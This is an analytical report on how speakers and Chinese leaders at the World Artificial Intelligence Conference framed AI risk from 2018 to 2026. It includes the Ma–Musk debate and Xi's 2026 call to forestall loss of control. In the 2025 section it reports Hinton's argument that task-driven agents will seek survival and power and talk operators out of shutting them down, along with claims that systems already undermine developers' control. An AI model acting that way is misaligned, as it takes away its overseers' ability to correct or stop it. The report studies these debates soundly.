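# How AI risk has been framed at China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2018 to 2026

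## The conference, its nine editions and the vocabulary of AI risk

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held yearly in Shanghai since 2018, has become China's main gathering on artificial intelligence. It combines a trade fair with about a hundred forums and, since 2024, has also been a diplomatic meeting. Chinese leaders, ministers, company founders and scientists speak there alongside foreign guests, and some discuss the technology's dangers. In 2019 Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, said at the conference that machines could never control humans. In 2026 President Xi Jinping ended his keynote (*Full text*, Xinhua, 2026) with a call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

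Ma was a businessman speaking in an unscripted conversation, while Xi, seven years later, was a head of state reading a prepared text. Comparing their remarks properly requires some knowledge of how the conference works, whose statements matter there, and what a few Chinese terms mean.

### From a national plan to a Shanghai event

WAIC began as an instrument of industrial policy. In July 2017 the Chinese government published its first dedicated AI strategy, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan aimed to make AI a new source of economic growth by 2020 and China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030 (Thome, 2026, *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*). It also treated standards and regulation as necessary for an AI power. Shanghai issued an implementing document that October and opened the first WAIC less than a year later.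 The city's action plan for 2019 to 2021 listed the conference among its "hub-type innovation platforms", which were meant to draw the world's innovation resources to Shanghai.

Seven bodies hosted the first edition, according to USITO's *China's top leadership endorses artificial intelligence* (2018): the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which does economic planning; the ministries for science and for industry; the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet; the Chinese academies of sciences and of engineering; and the Shanghai government. By 2023 the China Association for Science and Technology had joined them, according to a press briefing by the Shanghai Municipal Government (2023). Shanghai is nonetheless the conference's real owner. Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026) contrasts WAIC with the World Internet Conference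 in Wuzhen, which the CAC runs. At WAIC the CAC is one of several hosts, and most of the others promote industry or research.

The event's floor space has grown about twentyfold. The organisers' own report, World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2021), gives 5,000 square metres and 142 exhibitors for 2018, then 40,000 square metres and 324 exhibitors for 2021. The 2022 edition was smaller, but growth then resumed, and Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026* (2026) lists more than 1,100 companies on over 100,000 square metres. Attendance is harder to establish. China Daily's *World-class platform for AI cooperation and exchange* (2025) gives 72,000 guests for the first edition, and China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports more than 400,000 on-site visitors for the latest, while Sinica Podcast cites some 200,000 tickets. The larger number may count entries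 over four days. Risk is discussed at an event whose hosts measure success largely in sales, and China Daily opened its closing report with 20.36 billion yuan ($3 billion) in intended purchases.

### Nine editions

| Year | Dates | Theme | Most senior Chinese official reported | Main document on governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 17–19 September | A New Era Empowered by Artificial Intelligence | Liu He, vice-premier (spoke) | Shanghai Initiative for Safe and Secure AI Development |
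| 2019 | 29–31 August | Intelligent Connectivity, Infinite Possibilities | Li Qiang, Shanghai Party secretary (spoke) | AI Security and Rule of Law Guidelines |
| 2020 | opened 9 July | (billed as a "Cloud Summit", partly online) | Li Qiang, Shanghai Party secretary (spoke) | none identified |
| 2021 | 8–10 July | Intelligent Connectivity, a City Built by Many Minds (translated) | Li Qiang, Shanghai Party secretary (spoke) | Trustworthy AI White Paper |
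| 2022 | 1–3 September | Intelligent Connectivity, Infinite Multiverse | Jin Zhuanglong, head of the industry ministry (by video) | none identified |
| 2023 | 6–8 July | Intelligent Connectivity, Generating Future | Chen Jining, Shanghai Party secretary (attended) | Initiative on generative AI (announced in advance) |
| 2024 | 4–6 July | Governing AI for Good and for All | Li Qiang, premier (spoke) | Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance |
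| 2025 | 26–28 July | Global Solidarity in the AI Era | Li Qiang, premier (spoke) | Global AI Governance Action Plan |
| 2026 | 17–20 July | AI Partnership for a Brighter Future | Xi Jinping, president (spoke) | Chair's Statement |

Senior leaders were already involved in the conference in 2018. Liu He spoke at the opening ceremony, according to the notice by the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, *President Xi Jingping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018). *Nation aims to boost AI to benefit world* (He, 2018) quotes from the speech, in which Liu promised support for original research and called for countries to work together on the ethical and legal questions. Xi sent a letter, which Li Qiang, then the city's Party secretary, read aloud.

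For the next five years, no one of Liu's government rank appears in the reports. Li Qiang spoke in 2019, alongside a vice-minister of industry (He and He, 2019, *Shanghai striving to be nexus of artificial intelligence development*). He spoke again in 2020 (the city's notice, *The Cloud Summit of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2020 opened*, 2020) and in 2021, alongside the industry minister, Xiao Yaqing (Kankan News, 2021). Li, like Liu, sat on the Politburo, the Party's top body of about two dozen leaders, so the drop in rank was smaller than their job titles would imply, but he was speaking for Shanghai. *The 5th World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Wang, 2022) names only the main speakers in 2022, so a more senior official may have been in the audience. In 2023, Shanghai's new Party secretary and its mayor attended the opening (Information Office of Shanghai Municipality,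 2023, *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai*).

Li Qiang became premier in 2023 and returned in that role in 2024 and 2025. The 2024 edition was renamed the World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, and its theme was governance, whereas earlier themes had mostly celebrated connectivity. Xi first appeared in person in 2026, as Vaid (2026) reports in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*. So national leaders were present at the start, then left the event to the city and the industry ministry, and returned once it had become a venue for foreign policy.

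### Whose words carry weight

A leader's prepared speech carries the most authority. Chinese ministries, local governments and companies study such texts for wording they can reuse, and treat changes of wording as instructions, or at least as hints. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that officials and academics on the main stage in 2026 used careful language that companies will interpret and may benefit from following. Public speeches by Xi on AI are also rare. His fullest earlier remarks on the subject came in Politburo study sessions, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in the same collection, and outsiders saw only summaries. A topic's place in a speech matters too. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group observes there that safety used to come at the end of leaders' commentaries, or was mentioned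 briefly among other governance topics. A congratulatory letter like Xi's in 2018 shows approval of the event but has little room for policy.

The texts that the Chinese state issues as host come next. In ordinary diplomatic practice, a chair's statement is the host's own account of a meeting, and the guests do not sign it. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) is therefore good evidence of China's position but weak evidence of any commitment by Kazakhstan or Thailand, whose leaders attended. The 2024 Declaration and the 2025 Action Plan belong at about the same level, because the first is on record with the Foreign Ministry and the second with China's mission to the United Nations.

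Documents that carry only the name of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) deserve less attention than texts from a body with powers of its own. Despite their official-sounding title, the *WAIC Artificial Intelligence Security and Rule of Law Guidelines* (2019) had no named authors that the translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology could find. Two of the conference's forums put their names at the foot of the text, which was published as an image file inside a news article. The 2018 initiative had a similar standing. Industry experts and academicians presented it "on the sidelines", according to *Security paramount in AI field* (He, 2018). By contrast, the 2026 initiative on the governance of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) came from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which can turn its ideas into rules.

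Some forums rank above others. In 2023 the organisers described the programme as "1+1+2+10+N": an opening ceremony, a closing ceremony, two plenary sessions, ten themed forums and any number of others. The plenaries and themed forums show what the organisers want to feature most prominently. The other forums, close to a hundred in 2021, cover subjects from elderly care to chips, and their speakers usually represent a company, a university or only themselves. Audience size also varies with rank. In 2021 the opening ceremony drew 72.8 million online views, while the conference's governance forum, one of the five most watched forums, drew about 1.5 million.

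Closed meetings on the sidelines carry the least official weight. Scientists and former officials may speak more frankly there than on a stage, but the public sees only a statement by the participants, which binds no ministry. The statement's value depends on who signed it, and can be considerable.

Specific talk about danger tends to appear low in this order. Sacks found that the smaller sessions of 2026 discussed how to govern agents in more detail than the main stage did, including whether humanoid robots should have identity numbers from manufacture to disposal. The pattern goes back to the first conference in 2018. Xi's letter that year listed law, security, employment, ethics and governance as "new issues" in general terms. One day later, the sideline initiative warned of runaway AI and called for risk assessment and oversight of machines that improve or copy themselves, but no official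 had to act on it.

### Four terms

"Catastrophic risk" here means harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control over AI. The term excludes biased algorithms, leaked data and lost jobs, which are serious and which Chinese documents discuss at length. The five headings of the 2019 guidelines reflect where attention lay at the time: algorithm security, data security, intellectual property, employment and legal liability.

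"Loss of control" (失控, *shikong*) is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them, but speakers do not always use the term in this sense. The 2019 guidelines use similar wording for two other problems. They warn that opaque algorithms will lead to "a loss of control over technology", meaning that developers cannot explain how their systems reach decisions. A few paragraphs later, they describe a system going "out of control" because someone has attacked its data.

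*Anquan* (安全) is harder to translate because it covers both safety, meaning freedom from accidents, and security, meaning protection from attackers and from threats to the state. The Chinese title of the 2018 sideline initiative uses *anquan* once, and the English version translates it as "Safe and Secure". The same word in the title of the 2019 guidelines became "Security". Speakers also shift between the two senses. He's report on the initiative goes from self-replicating machines to a manager at the internet company Tencent, for whom the subject was fraud detection.

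*Kekong* (可控), "controllable", is even vaguer, and it usually appears with *anquan* in the set phrase *anquan kekong*. New America's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese industry pledge renders the phrase as "secure/safe and controllable". Arcesati lists political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology among the things that "control" can mean in Chinese AI policy. The sentence "We must ensure that AI is secure and controllable" would fit into almost any official speech, but different readers will understand it differently. An official in charge of online content will take it to mean that chatbots must not produce text the Party forbids. A network engineer will take it to mean that intruders must not be able to steal the data or hijack the system. A planner who worries about American export controls will read it as a demand for Chinese chips and software that no foreign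 government can cut off. Of these readers, only an AI safety researcher will take it to mean that people must be able to correct the system and shut it down.

A model can satisfy some of these readings and fail others. A thoroughly censored model running on Chinese chips satisfies the first and third readers but could still resist being switched off. An obedient, well-guarded model on American chips fails only the planner's test.

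The word also has a loose everyday use. In its report on the conference's first safety forum, the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* (2018) described a conservative school of thought which holds that AI must always remain *kekong* as it develops, which sounds like the fourth reading. The next sentence uses the same word for a "controllable" revival of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines, and for keeping unemployment within a "controllable" range.

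The meaning of the phrase depends on its context. In June 2019 the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee (2019) published eight principles for AI, the fifth of which is titled *anquan kekong*. Under this principle, AI systems should be transparent, explainable and reliable, and people should be able to audit, supervise and trace them. This is a form of human control, but one that engineers want for any complicated machine. In the eighth principle, the committee separately calls for continuing research into the potential risks of more advanced AI in the future. The phrase alone is not evidence of concern about catastrophe, even if the English translation suggests it is, but the fourth reading becomes likely when a speaker also mentions shutdown, self-replication or tests for dangerous capabilities.

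A change in how WAIC frames risk would therefore have to show in which dangers people name, how serious they say these are, and what they propose to do about them. The setting also matters because a warning from the president in 2026 is a different event from one in a side room in 2018, even if the wording is similar. Did the dismissal Ma voiced in 2019 turn into engagement with catastrophic risk, and if so, in which of the conference's channels?

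## What main-stage speakers said about AI escaping control

Ma spoke from the main stage, where invited founders and scientists share a platform with officials without committing the state to anything.

### The debate of 2019

On 29 August 2019 Ma discussed AI, Mars, jobs, schools and falling birth rates with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, which was then building a factory in Shanghai. Bloomberg News' *The Time a Jet-Lagged Musk Made Alibaba's Jack Ma Sound Grounded* called the exchange the highlight of the conference. Boreham and Ding's *Musk, Ma differ on status of computers vs humans* printed a transcript, which shows that Ma's argument went beyond the line people remember.

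Caixin's *When Elon Met Jack* (2019), a set of lightly edited extracts, quotes Ma as saying that people can never create "another thing" smarter than themselves. In the transcript he says "another animal", and he had remarked earlier that man cannot even make a mosquito. The claim is easier to defend if it covers only living creatures, but Ma was using it to explain why machines could never control people. That explanation works only if the claim also covers computers.

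Ma argued that people had invented computers, but no computer had ever invented a person. On this view, the maker stays superior to the thing made. Musk replied that people can "definitely make things smarter than ourselves" and are not the last step in evolution. He cited Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go master Lee Sedol by four games to one. Ma answered that playing Go against a computer was as stupid as racing a car on foot. But the comparison weakens Ma's argument, because cars are an example of people making something that outperforms them.

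Ma said that intelligence differs from running speed, as his argument required. He called computers "clever", which comes from knowledge, and people "smart", which comes from experience. The distinction sounded like a quibble in English, but Ma had drawn it better in Chinese a year earlier, in a speech preserved in Fujian University of Technology's *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*, a compilation of talks from the first conference. He said then that machines would certainly become more *congming* (聪明, clever) than people but could never acquire *zhihui* (智慧, wisdom), values, dreams or love. He added that a machine has only a chip while a person has a heart, two words that are both pronounced *xin* in Chinese. Ma never denied that machines would outperform people at most mental tasks, and in 2019 he told Musk he was sure they would be "much more clever".

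No later event can refute the claim about wisdom, because nobody has a test for it. The claim also gives little support to Ma's conclusion, since a system could outplan and outwit the people in charge of it without loving anyone. Most people would find such a system more alarming than one that loved people.

Musk's best argument was that AI was solving problems with more and more "degrees of freedom", meaning more ways for a situation to develop. It had moved from draughts to chess to Go, and would in the end reach reality itself. Later events favour Musk on this point. Fan reported that Zhang Bo, a senior computer scientist at Tsinghua University, told the 2023 conference that earlier AI could perform only single tasks in limited fields, whereas ChatGPT could handle many tasks in an open one. Zhang called this a major breakthrough. It is roughly the step beyond board games that Musk had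 predicted and Ma had dismissed, but it does not justify Musk's use of "guaranteed" for an extrapolation.

Ma and Musk paid the least attention to the premise most important to loss of control, that people can correct AI. Ma said that the disasters people feared from AI would really be human mistakes, and that people would correct them. If people can always correct a system, they cannot lose control of it. Musk never answered this directly. He did say that machines work so much faster than people that talking to a person would be like "talking to a tree", which is a reason to think that human corrections would come too late. But his remedy was a brain implant of the kind his company Neuralink was developing, so that people could keep up. He said of the machines, "I hope they're nice." He proposed no rules or safety tests, and neither man explained how a machine that had overtaken people would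 escape their control.

### Whom Ma spoke for

Ma came across better than Musk to Bloomberg News, which found Musk erratic and Ma "more reasonable", but that doesn't show how many listeners agreed with Ma that machines could not possibly control humans. CGTN (2019), the state broadcaster's international channel, presented both sides and then itself called AI a "fascinating yet dangerous technology". It probably would not have added that if Ma's confidence had been an official line.

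Ma also held no office that would have made it one. *Jack Ma, Elon Musk Debate on Humanity's Future* (Wang, 2019) reports that he was less than two weeks from stepping down as Alibaba's executive chairman. *Alibaba's Jack Ma wants AI to serve, not lord over, humans* (Ding, 2025) recounts that he later clashed with the Communist Party over regulation of private business and largely disappeared from public view for several years. Speaking to Alibaba staff in April 2025, Ma said that technologists had a responsibility to ensure that AI supports humankind. People can fail in a responsibility, so he conceded a little more here than he had with "impossible". By then Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had made artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level intellectual abilities, the company's "primary objective".

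The broader idea that danger lies in people rather than machines did have supporters in China. Yuan argued for it from Marxist premises in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* The paper holds that AI's benefits and risks both come from its use, which depends on how a society organises production. On this account, the main concern is the economic system in which people use AI, rather than a machine escaping by itself.

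Ma's fellow founders, though, had not followed him on the main stage in 2018. Pony Ma, the founder of Tencent and no relation, asked the industry whether AI could be made knowable, controllable, usable and reliable. Under "controllable" (*kekong*), he asked how to prevent AI from harming the interests of individuals or of humanity as a whole, and whether a particular person must ultimately answer for an AI's decisions. *Business leaders have their say on AI* (Zhang, 2018) gave the four questions in English as whether AI would be "known, controlled, available and reliable", and left out the reference to humanity. Pony Ma's own examples were modest. *Tencent's Pony Ma Calls For New AI Safeguards at Global Industry Forum* (Xu, 2018) reported his warning that criminals were using AI to hide computer viruses and to aim online fraud more precisely.

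Robin Li, the founder of the search company Baidu, called *anquan kekong* (secure and controllable) the highest principle of AI, and said AI existed to help people learn and grow, not to replace or surpass them. Synced's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2018 Day One* (2018) includes "replacing" in its English summary but omits "surpass". Li did not describe how a system might become uncontrollable. The worries he discussed were privacy and unemployment, and he took only privacy seriously.

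Other founders did not mention danger in the speeches that Fujian University of Technology compiled. Lei Jun of the electronics company Xiaomi talked about connecting household devices. Liu Qingfeng of the speech-recognition company iFlytek treated the move from specialised to general AI as the next research goal.

In 2018, the founders' positions ranged from dismissal to indifference to treating the question as open, and Jack Ma's was the most confident. The fame of the 2019 debate has made it look more representative than it was. This evidence does not establish what speakers said at the three editions that followed.

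### July 2023, after ChatGPT

The 2023 conference was the first since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had brought the subject widespread attention. Musk returned, this time by video, and opened with a more conventional warning than in 2019. He defined AGI as computer intelligence that outdoes all humans at everything, and said "we should be very careful" with it. DesignRush's *Elon Musk Renews Push for Tighter AI Regulations* quotes him calling it "something we should be concerned about". He also asked for regulatory oversight, which he had not done in his 2019 conversation with Ma.

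Musk gave the warning in a short speech that also had other purposes. He repeated an offer to share Tesla's self-driving discoveries with rivals and predicted that there would be more robots than people, according to The Star's *Elon Musk lauds China’s AI prowess while warning of tech’s dangers* (2023). Qu and Cao pointed out in *Elon Musk says he has faith in China’s ability to develop AI* that he praised Chinese ability in AI but did not address the American export controls that were holding it back.

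Chinese readers who relied on Huanqiu's news report on the opening, *世界人工智能大会(WAIC 2023)开幕 合力打造全球顶尖人工智能盛会* (2023), would not have learned that Musk thought AI might go wrong. The report has him saying that the gap in computing power between machines and living things was widening every year, and that this made the present the most critical period for human civilisation. It mentions neither his concern about AGI nor his call for oversight.

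Huanqiu's account of the other speakers contains no warning about AI escaping control either. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that open source was the only way to make AI platforms safe, beneficial and practical. Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist and Turing Award winner, said the next important goal was robots with several senses that could learn new skills by themselves.

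Zhang Bo came closer to the problem of control. Fan reports that Zhang asked an early version of ChatGPT for the words of Tsinghua University's school song, and it made them up. Zhang gave it the correct words and asked again several times, but got nonsense each time. He concluded that such models have two weaknesses, unpredictable output and a failure to correct known errors, and that scientists must fully understand how they work internally. The song error was harmless, but Zhang's failure to correct it contrasts with Jack Ma's optimism, which rested on people's ability to correct mistakes.

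### 2025: a tiger, a slide and some red lines

The organisers gave the first keynote of the 2025 conference in Shanghai to Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks laid the ground for today's AI and won him a Nobel Prize in 2024. Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the technology's dangers, and in December 2024 he put the chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent. His talk, "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?", followed a speech by Premier Li Qiang, who opened the event on 26 July with a call for consensus on balancing development and security, according to the Taipei Times.

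Hinton began by explaining how language models work. *WAIC2025：AI加速重构产业生态* (Song and Chen, 2025) reports that he compared words to Lego bricks. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers and adjusts them until the word fits its neighbours, as if the bricks could change shape to shake hands. Hinton thinks people understand language in essentially the same way. If he is right, Jack Ma's distinction between clever machines and people who truly understand largely disappears.

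Hinton then argued that the agents people are building to carry out tasks will want to survive, because they cannot finish otherwise, and to gain more control, because control helps with almost any task. He thinks an off switch will fail because an agent cleverer than its operators would persuade them not to use it. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) quotes him as saying that people would be "like three-year-olds" among adults. Musk had left this step out of his argument in 2019.

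Hinton then compared humanity to someone who keeps a tiger cub as a pet, a comparison that reporters picked up. He said the cub is charming but will grow, so the owner must either train it never to attack or get rid of it. "For AI, we have no way to eliminate it," Hinton said, so the only option left is training.

Hinton's tiger comparison is a little misleading, because people already know how grown tigers behave, while Hinton was predicting that AI agents trained to complete tasks will develop a drive to preserve themselves and gain power. That week he had signed the Shanghai Consensus, in which Chinese and Western scientists said that some existing systems already show signs of undermining their developers' control.

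Hinton proposed that national AI safety institutes and research networks form an international community to work on training AI that does not want to take power from people. Each country would do its own research and share the results. He told Jin and Qian that states would co-operate because no government wants AI to take over, and any that found a way to prevent it would gladly tell the others. Song and Chen add a comparison with raising children, in which families disagree about how to make a child clever but all want the child to be good.

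The proposal works only if a country can share its method for making an AI well behaved without also revealing what makes the AI powerful. Another speaker at the same forum pointed out that a common interest in avoiding AI takeover does not stop each country from wanting to develop powerful AI first.

Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, had briefed the Politburo on AI that April. His talk divided the history of AI into stages and looked ahead to "intent-driven" systems, which would work out for themselves how to reach a goal set by a person. One slide dealt with safety. According to *Special Edition*, the newsletter of the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, Zheng said that AI was already showing a capacity to improve itself. He said that once AI was in charge of its own training, it would develop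 faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also warned that companies or countries that rushed to deploy AI might gain a temporary advantage but weaken human oversight.

This is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Musk had mentioned the same process in 2019, when he told Ma that AI would eventually write its own software, but he was talking about jobs, whereas Zheng presented it as a route to losing control. Concordia AI considered Zheng's remarks notable because he had not spoken publicly on such risks before, and because of whom he had briefed. However, the warning was only one slide, and Concordia AI looks for such warnings. Song and Chen reported Zheng's stages of AI but left out the warning. They are very unlikely to have been avoiding the subject, since the same article reports Hinton saying that AGI might go out of control (*shikong*)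 and bring disaster.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, spoke on the same stage with Harry Shum, who had run AI research at Microsoft and now chaired the council of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Schmidt wanted China and the United States to agree on red lines, meaning things that AI systems must never do or be able to do. Song and Chen give two of his examples, control of weapons and self-replication. He thought rivalry was healthy in other areas, as it had been between Google and Microsoft. As a model for building trust, he pointed to the establishment of diplomatic relations between the two countries. According to a press release (WAIC, 2025), he said the difficulty was the lack of agreement on "who defines the boundaries of use". Tang (2025) reports in *Google Ex-CEO Eric Schmidt Urges Global Cooperation on AI Rules* that he wanted the parties to settle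 key issues by discussion.

Shum proposed joint basic research and regular talks on particular topics. Shanghai Municipal Government's *How can China and the US shape the future of AI together* (2025) also stresses his wish for continued dialogue. Concordia AI reports that both men said China and the US must work together to keep AI under human control.

Schmidt observed that China's leading models are mostly open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, while America's are mostly closed. He also wanted to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, but he did not resolve the difficulty that open-weight models pose for that goal. A ban on self-replication is hard to enforce on a model that thousands of people have already copied and can retrain. If the two governments ever negotiate such a ban, they will have to decide whether it applies when a developer publishes a model or only when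 somebody uses it, and their decision will burden Chinese companies more than American ones.

### Guests and hosts

The choice of foreign guests changed over these years. In 2018, the foreign speakers listed by Synced included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who spoke about ethics and wanted AI to enhance human skills, and Michael Jordan of Berkeley, who wanted engineers to model AI on markets. Both were there as leading researchers. Musk spoke about machine superiority in Shanghai in 2019, but he was also a major investor in the city, and Bloomberg News interpreted his presence as a signal to Washington during a trade conflict.

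In 2025 the organisers invited several people known in large part for their views on catastrophic risk. Hinton spoke at the main forum, as did Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Hinton also spoke with Zhou Bowen, the head of the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, at a session on science, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025). He took part in that year's new plenary on safety as well. Bengio spoke again by remote link in 2026, when Xi gave the keynote.

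What Chinese speakers chose to say is better evidence of the host's views than the guest list, because a host can invite different people without changing its mind, and famous foreigners lend prestige to an event whatever they say. Two of the Chinese speakers can be compared across time. Shum spoke in 2018 as a Microsoft executive, under his Chinese name Shen Xiangyang, and Synced quoted him on data, cloud computing and a "wonderful opportunity". Yao talked about robots in 2023, but in 2025 he said that AGI seemed to be arriving faster than people had imagined and that safety therefore mattered more. Both comparisons are imperfect, because Shum had changed jobs in between and Huanqiu gave Yao only a few lines in 2023, but they suggest the same shift as Zheng's slide. Zhou also told the 2025 forum that safety was as important as development, and asked for AI with protection built in, like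 an immune system, instead of a firewall around it. The shift may well have begun in 2024, since Concordia AI found that safety also received substantial emphasis in that year's main forum.

All four are scientists or research administrators. Company founders show much less sign of a shift. Xu Li, who runs the AI company SenseTime, began his 2025 keynote by asking where intelligence comes from, according to SenseTime's *A Decade of AI Evolution*. Yan Junjie, the founder of the model developer MiniMax, said people were already using AI in ways its designers had never expected, such as deciphering ancient scripts, and presented this as good news. He also said the cost of AI would become very *kekong* (controllable) because many companies would own it.

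## How China's leaders spoke about risk, 2018 to 2026

Chinese leaders read out prepared texts at WAIC, and none has argued about AI's dangers on stage as Musk and Ma did. The texts change so little from year to year that a single new phrase can be news. Four texts span the period: Xi's congratulatory letter of 2018, Li Qiang's speeches as premier in 2024 and 2025, and Xi's keynote of 17 July 2026.

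| Text | Risks named | Place in the text | Remedy proposed | Set against the risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi's letter, 2018 | "New issues" in law, security, employment, ethics and government | Part of one sentence, after praise of AI | Cooperation and joint study between countries | The "development opportunity" |
| Li's speech, 2024 (summary) | "New challenges" in law, security, employment and ethics | End of the opening passage; last of three proposals | Shared rules and standards, and an international mechanism open to all | The "intelligence dividend"; free trade in equipment |
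| Li's speech, 2025 (summary) | None specified | Opening passage; last of three proposals | A global framework of rules, and a new world AI organisation | AI as a public good for every country |
| Xi's keynote, 2026 | Inherent and secondary risks; abuse and malicious use; loss of control | Second of four proposals; again just before the end | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Openness; opposition to "overstretching" national security |

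### From "new issues" to human control

In a single sentence of the 2018 letter, Xi wrote that countries should both seize the chance for development and deal with the "new issues" that AI raised. The Chinese word for "issues", *keti* (课题), does not suggest harm. It can also mean a research project, and China Daily (2018) translated it as "subjects".

China Daily's bilingual text of the letter translates the last item on the list as "governance", which a reader today would take to mean rules for AI. The Chinese phrase, *zhengfu zhili* (政府治理), refers to how governments govern, and the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization translated it clumsily but more accurately as "government governance". Xi's list therefore covered AI's effects on the work of officials as well as on jobs and the law.

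Li Qiang had read Xi's letter aloud in 2018. According to *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony of 2024 World AI Conference* (2024), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he recalled it when he spoke as premier six years later, then listed new challenges in "law, security, employment and moral ethics". His list left out Xi's item on government and added no new ones, although ChatGPT had been released since the letter.

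Li's remedy, the last of his three proposals, was for countries to align their strategies, rules and technical standards so that AI stays "safe, reliable, and controllable" and always fits the basic interests and values of mankind. He described the result he wanted but did not add that people must stay in charge of the machines. In his first proposal, which was more concrete, he asked for free trade in equipment, data flows across borders and stable supply chains. These requests are easiest to understand as complaints about American limits on chip sales.

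In 2025 Li dropped the list. He said that AI's risks had "drawn widespread attention", reporting other people's worries without endorsing them, and that the world needed more agreement on how to balance development with *anquan*. The Taipei Times translated the word as "security", while Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter that published the official summary in English, used "safety". Li also quoted Xi, who had visited Shanghai that April and asked for more "safe and reliable" AI products, where the word roughly means ordinary product safety.

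But Li then said that humanity should harness and control AI however it evolves, a point missing from the 2024 summary. The sentence includes no mechanism for doing so and no estimate of the danger, though by saying "however it evolves" Li conceded that nobody knows where AI is going.

Li's most vivid warning in 2025 was about exclusion. *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (Sobhan, 2025) reports that he warned AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The official summary does not include that phrase. Both of Li's speeches call for caution because China published only summaries of them, so a missing phrase does not prove that he never said it.

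*President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), the summary of Xi's keynote by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes the phrase about human control but omits the sentence about loss of control. That sentence was still public, because the full text came out on the same day. If Xi's speech had been published only in summary, as Li's was, the most discussed line of the 2026 conference would be unknown. Part of the apparent change between 2025 and 2026 may come from this difference in the record.

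### The keynote of 2026, phrase by phrase

Xi began with four questions for humanity. The official English version of the first is "How to get along with thinking machines?" *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (2026), a translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, is closer to the more dramatic Chinese, which asks how humans are to live with machines "when machines begin to think". Jack Ma had told the same conference that machines could be clever but never wise. Xi spoke as if machines would think, but a rhetorical question is weak evidence of what he believes about machine minds.

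He then made four proposals, on openness, risk, culture and global governance. The second opens with a call to strengthen "risk-awareness" and keep AI *anquan kekong* ("secure and controllable"), an old formula. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, traces the changing meaning of "controllable" in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026). In the 2010s it referred vaguely to state control over the hardware and software behind AI. From the early 2020s some officials also used it for human control of AI in general, and in industry it now also refers to keeping automated plants in order.

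Xi asked countries to take both **inherent and secondary risks (内生和衍生风险)** seriously. Sheehan thinks the pair became prominent through the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a national document from 2025. The framework lists flawed models, flawed algorithms and poor training data among the inherent risks. Secondary risks arise when people misuse the technology, and the framework says the results could even be catastrophic. The official English translation omits the term for secondary risks, so foreign readers had little chance to learn it before Xi used it.

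An inherent risk can therefore be as minor as a badly cleaned dataset. It can also be misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend, since that too is a flaw in a model. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance and contributed to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), translates the two terms as "internal" and "external". Loke sees an overlap between the first and Western worries about misalignment and loss of control, and between the second and worries about misuse. The categories match only loosely, because "inherent" also covers many faults that would not worry safety researchers, and in the passage that Sheehan quotes, the drafters mention catastrophe in connection with misuse.

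**Early warning and emergency response (风险预警、应急响应).** Xi wanted laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Sheehan notes that officials have used the terms regularly for a year or two and warns safety researchers against reading too much into them. China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with "content risks", meaning output that the state forbids, but also covered data leaks, cyberattacks and tampering with models.

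Xi had asked for much the same before. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) shows him calling for AI laws, regulations and risk monitoring in April 2025, at the first Politburo session on AI since 2018. Monitoring and emergency response work only if people can see the problem and still act on it, so they would fail against a system that hid what it was doing or that its operators could no longer stop. Testing models for such behaviour before release would address the problem earlier, but Xi's list does not include it. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China nevertheless predicts, in DigiChina's collection, that the speech will lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and to stricter limits on what companies may publish.

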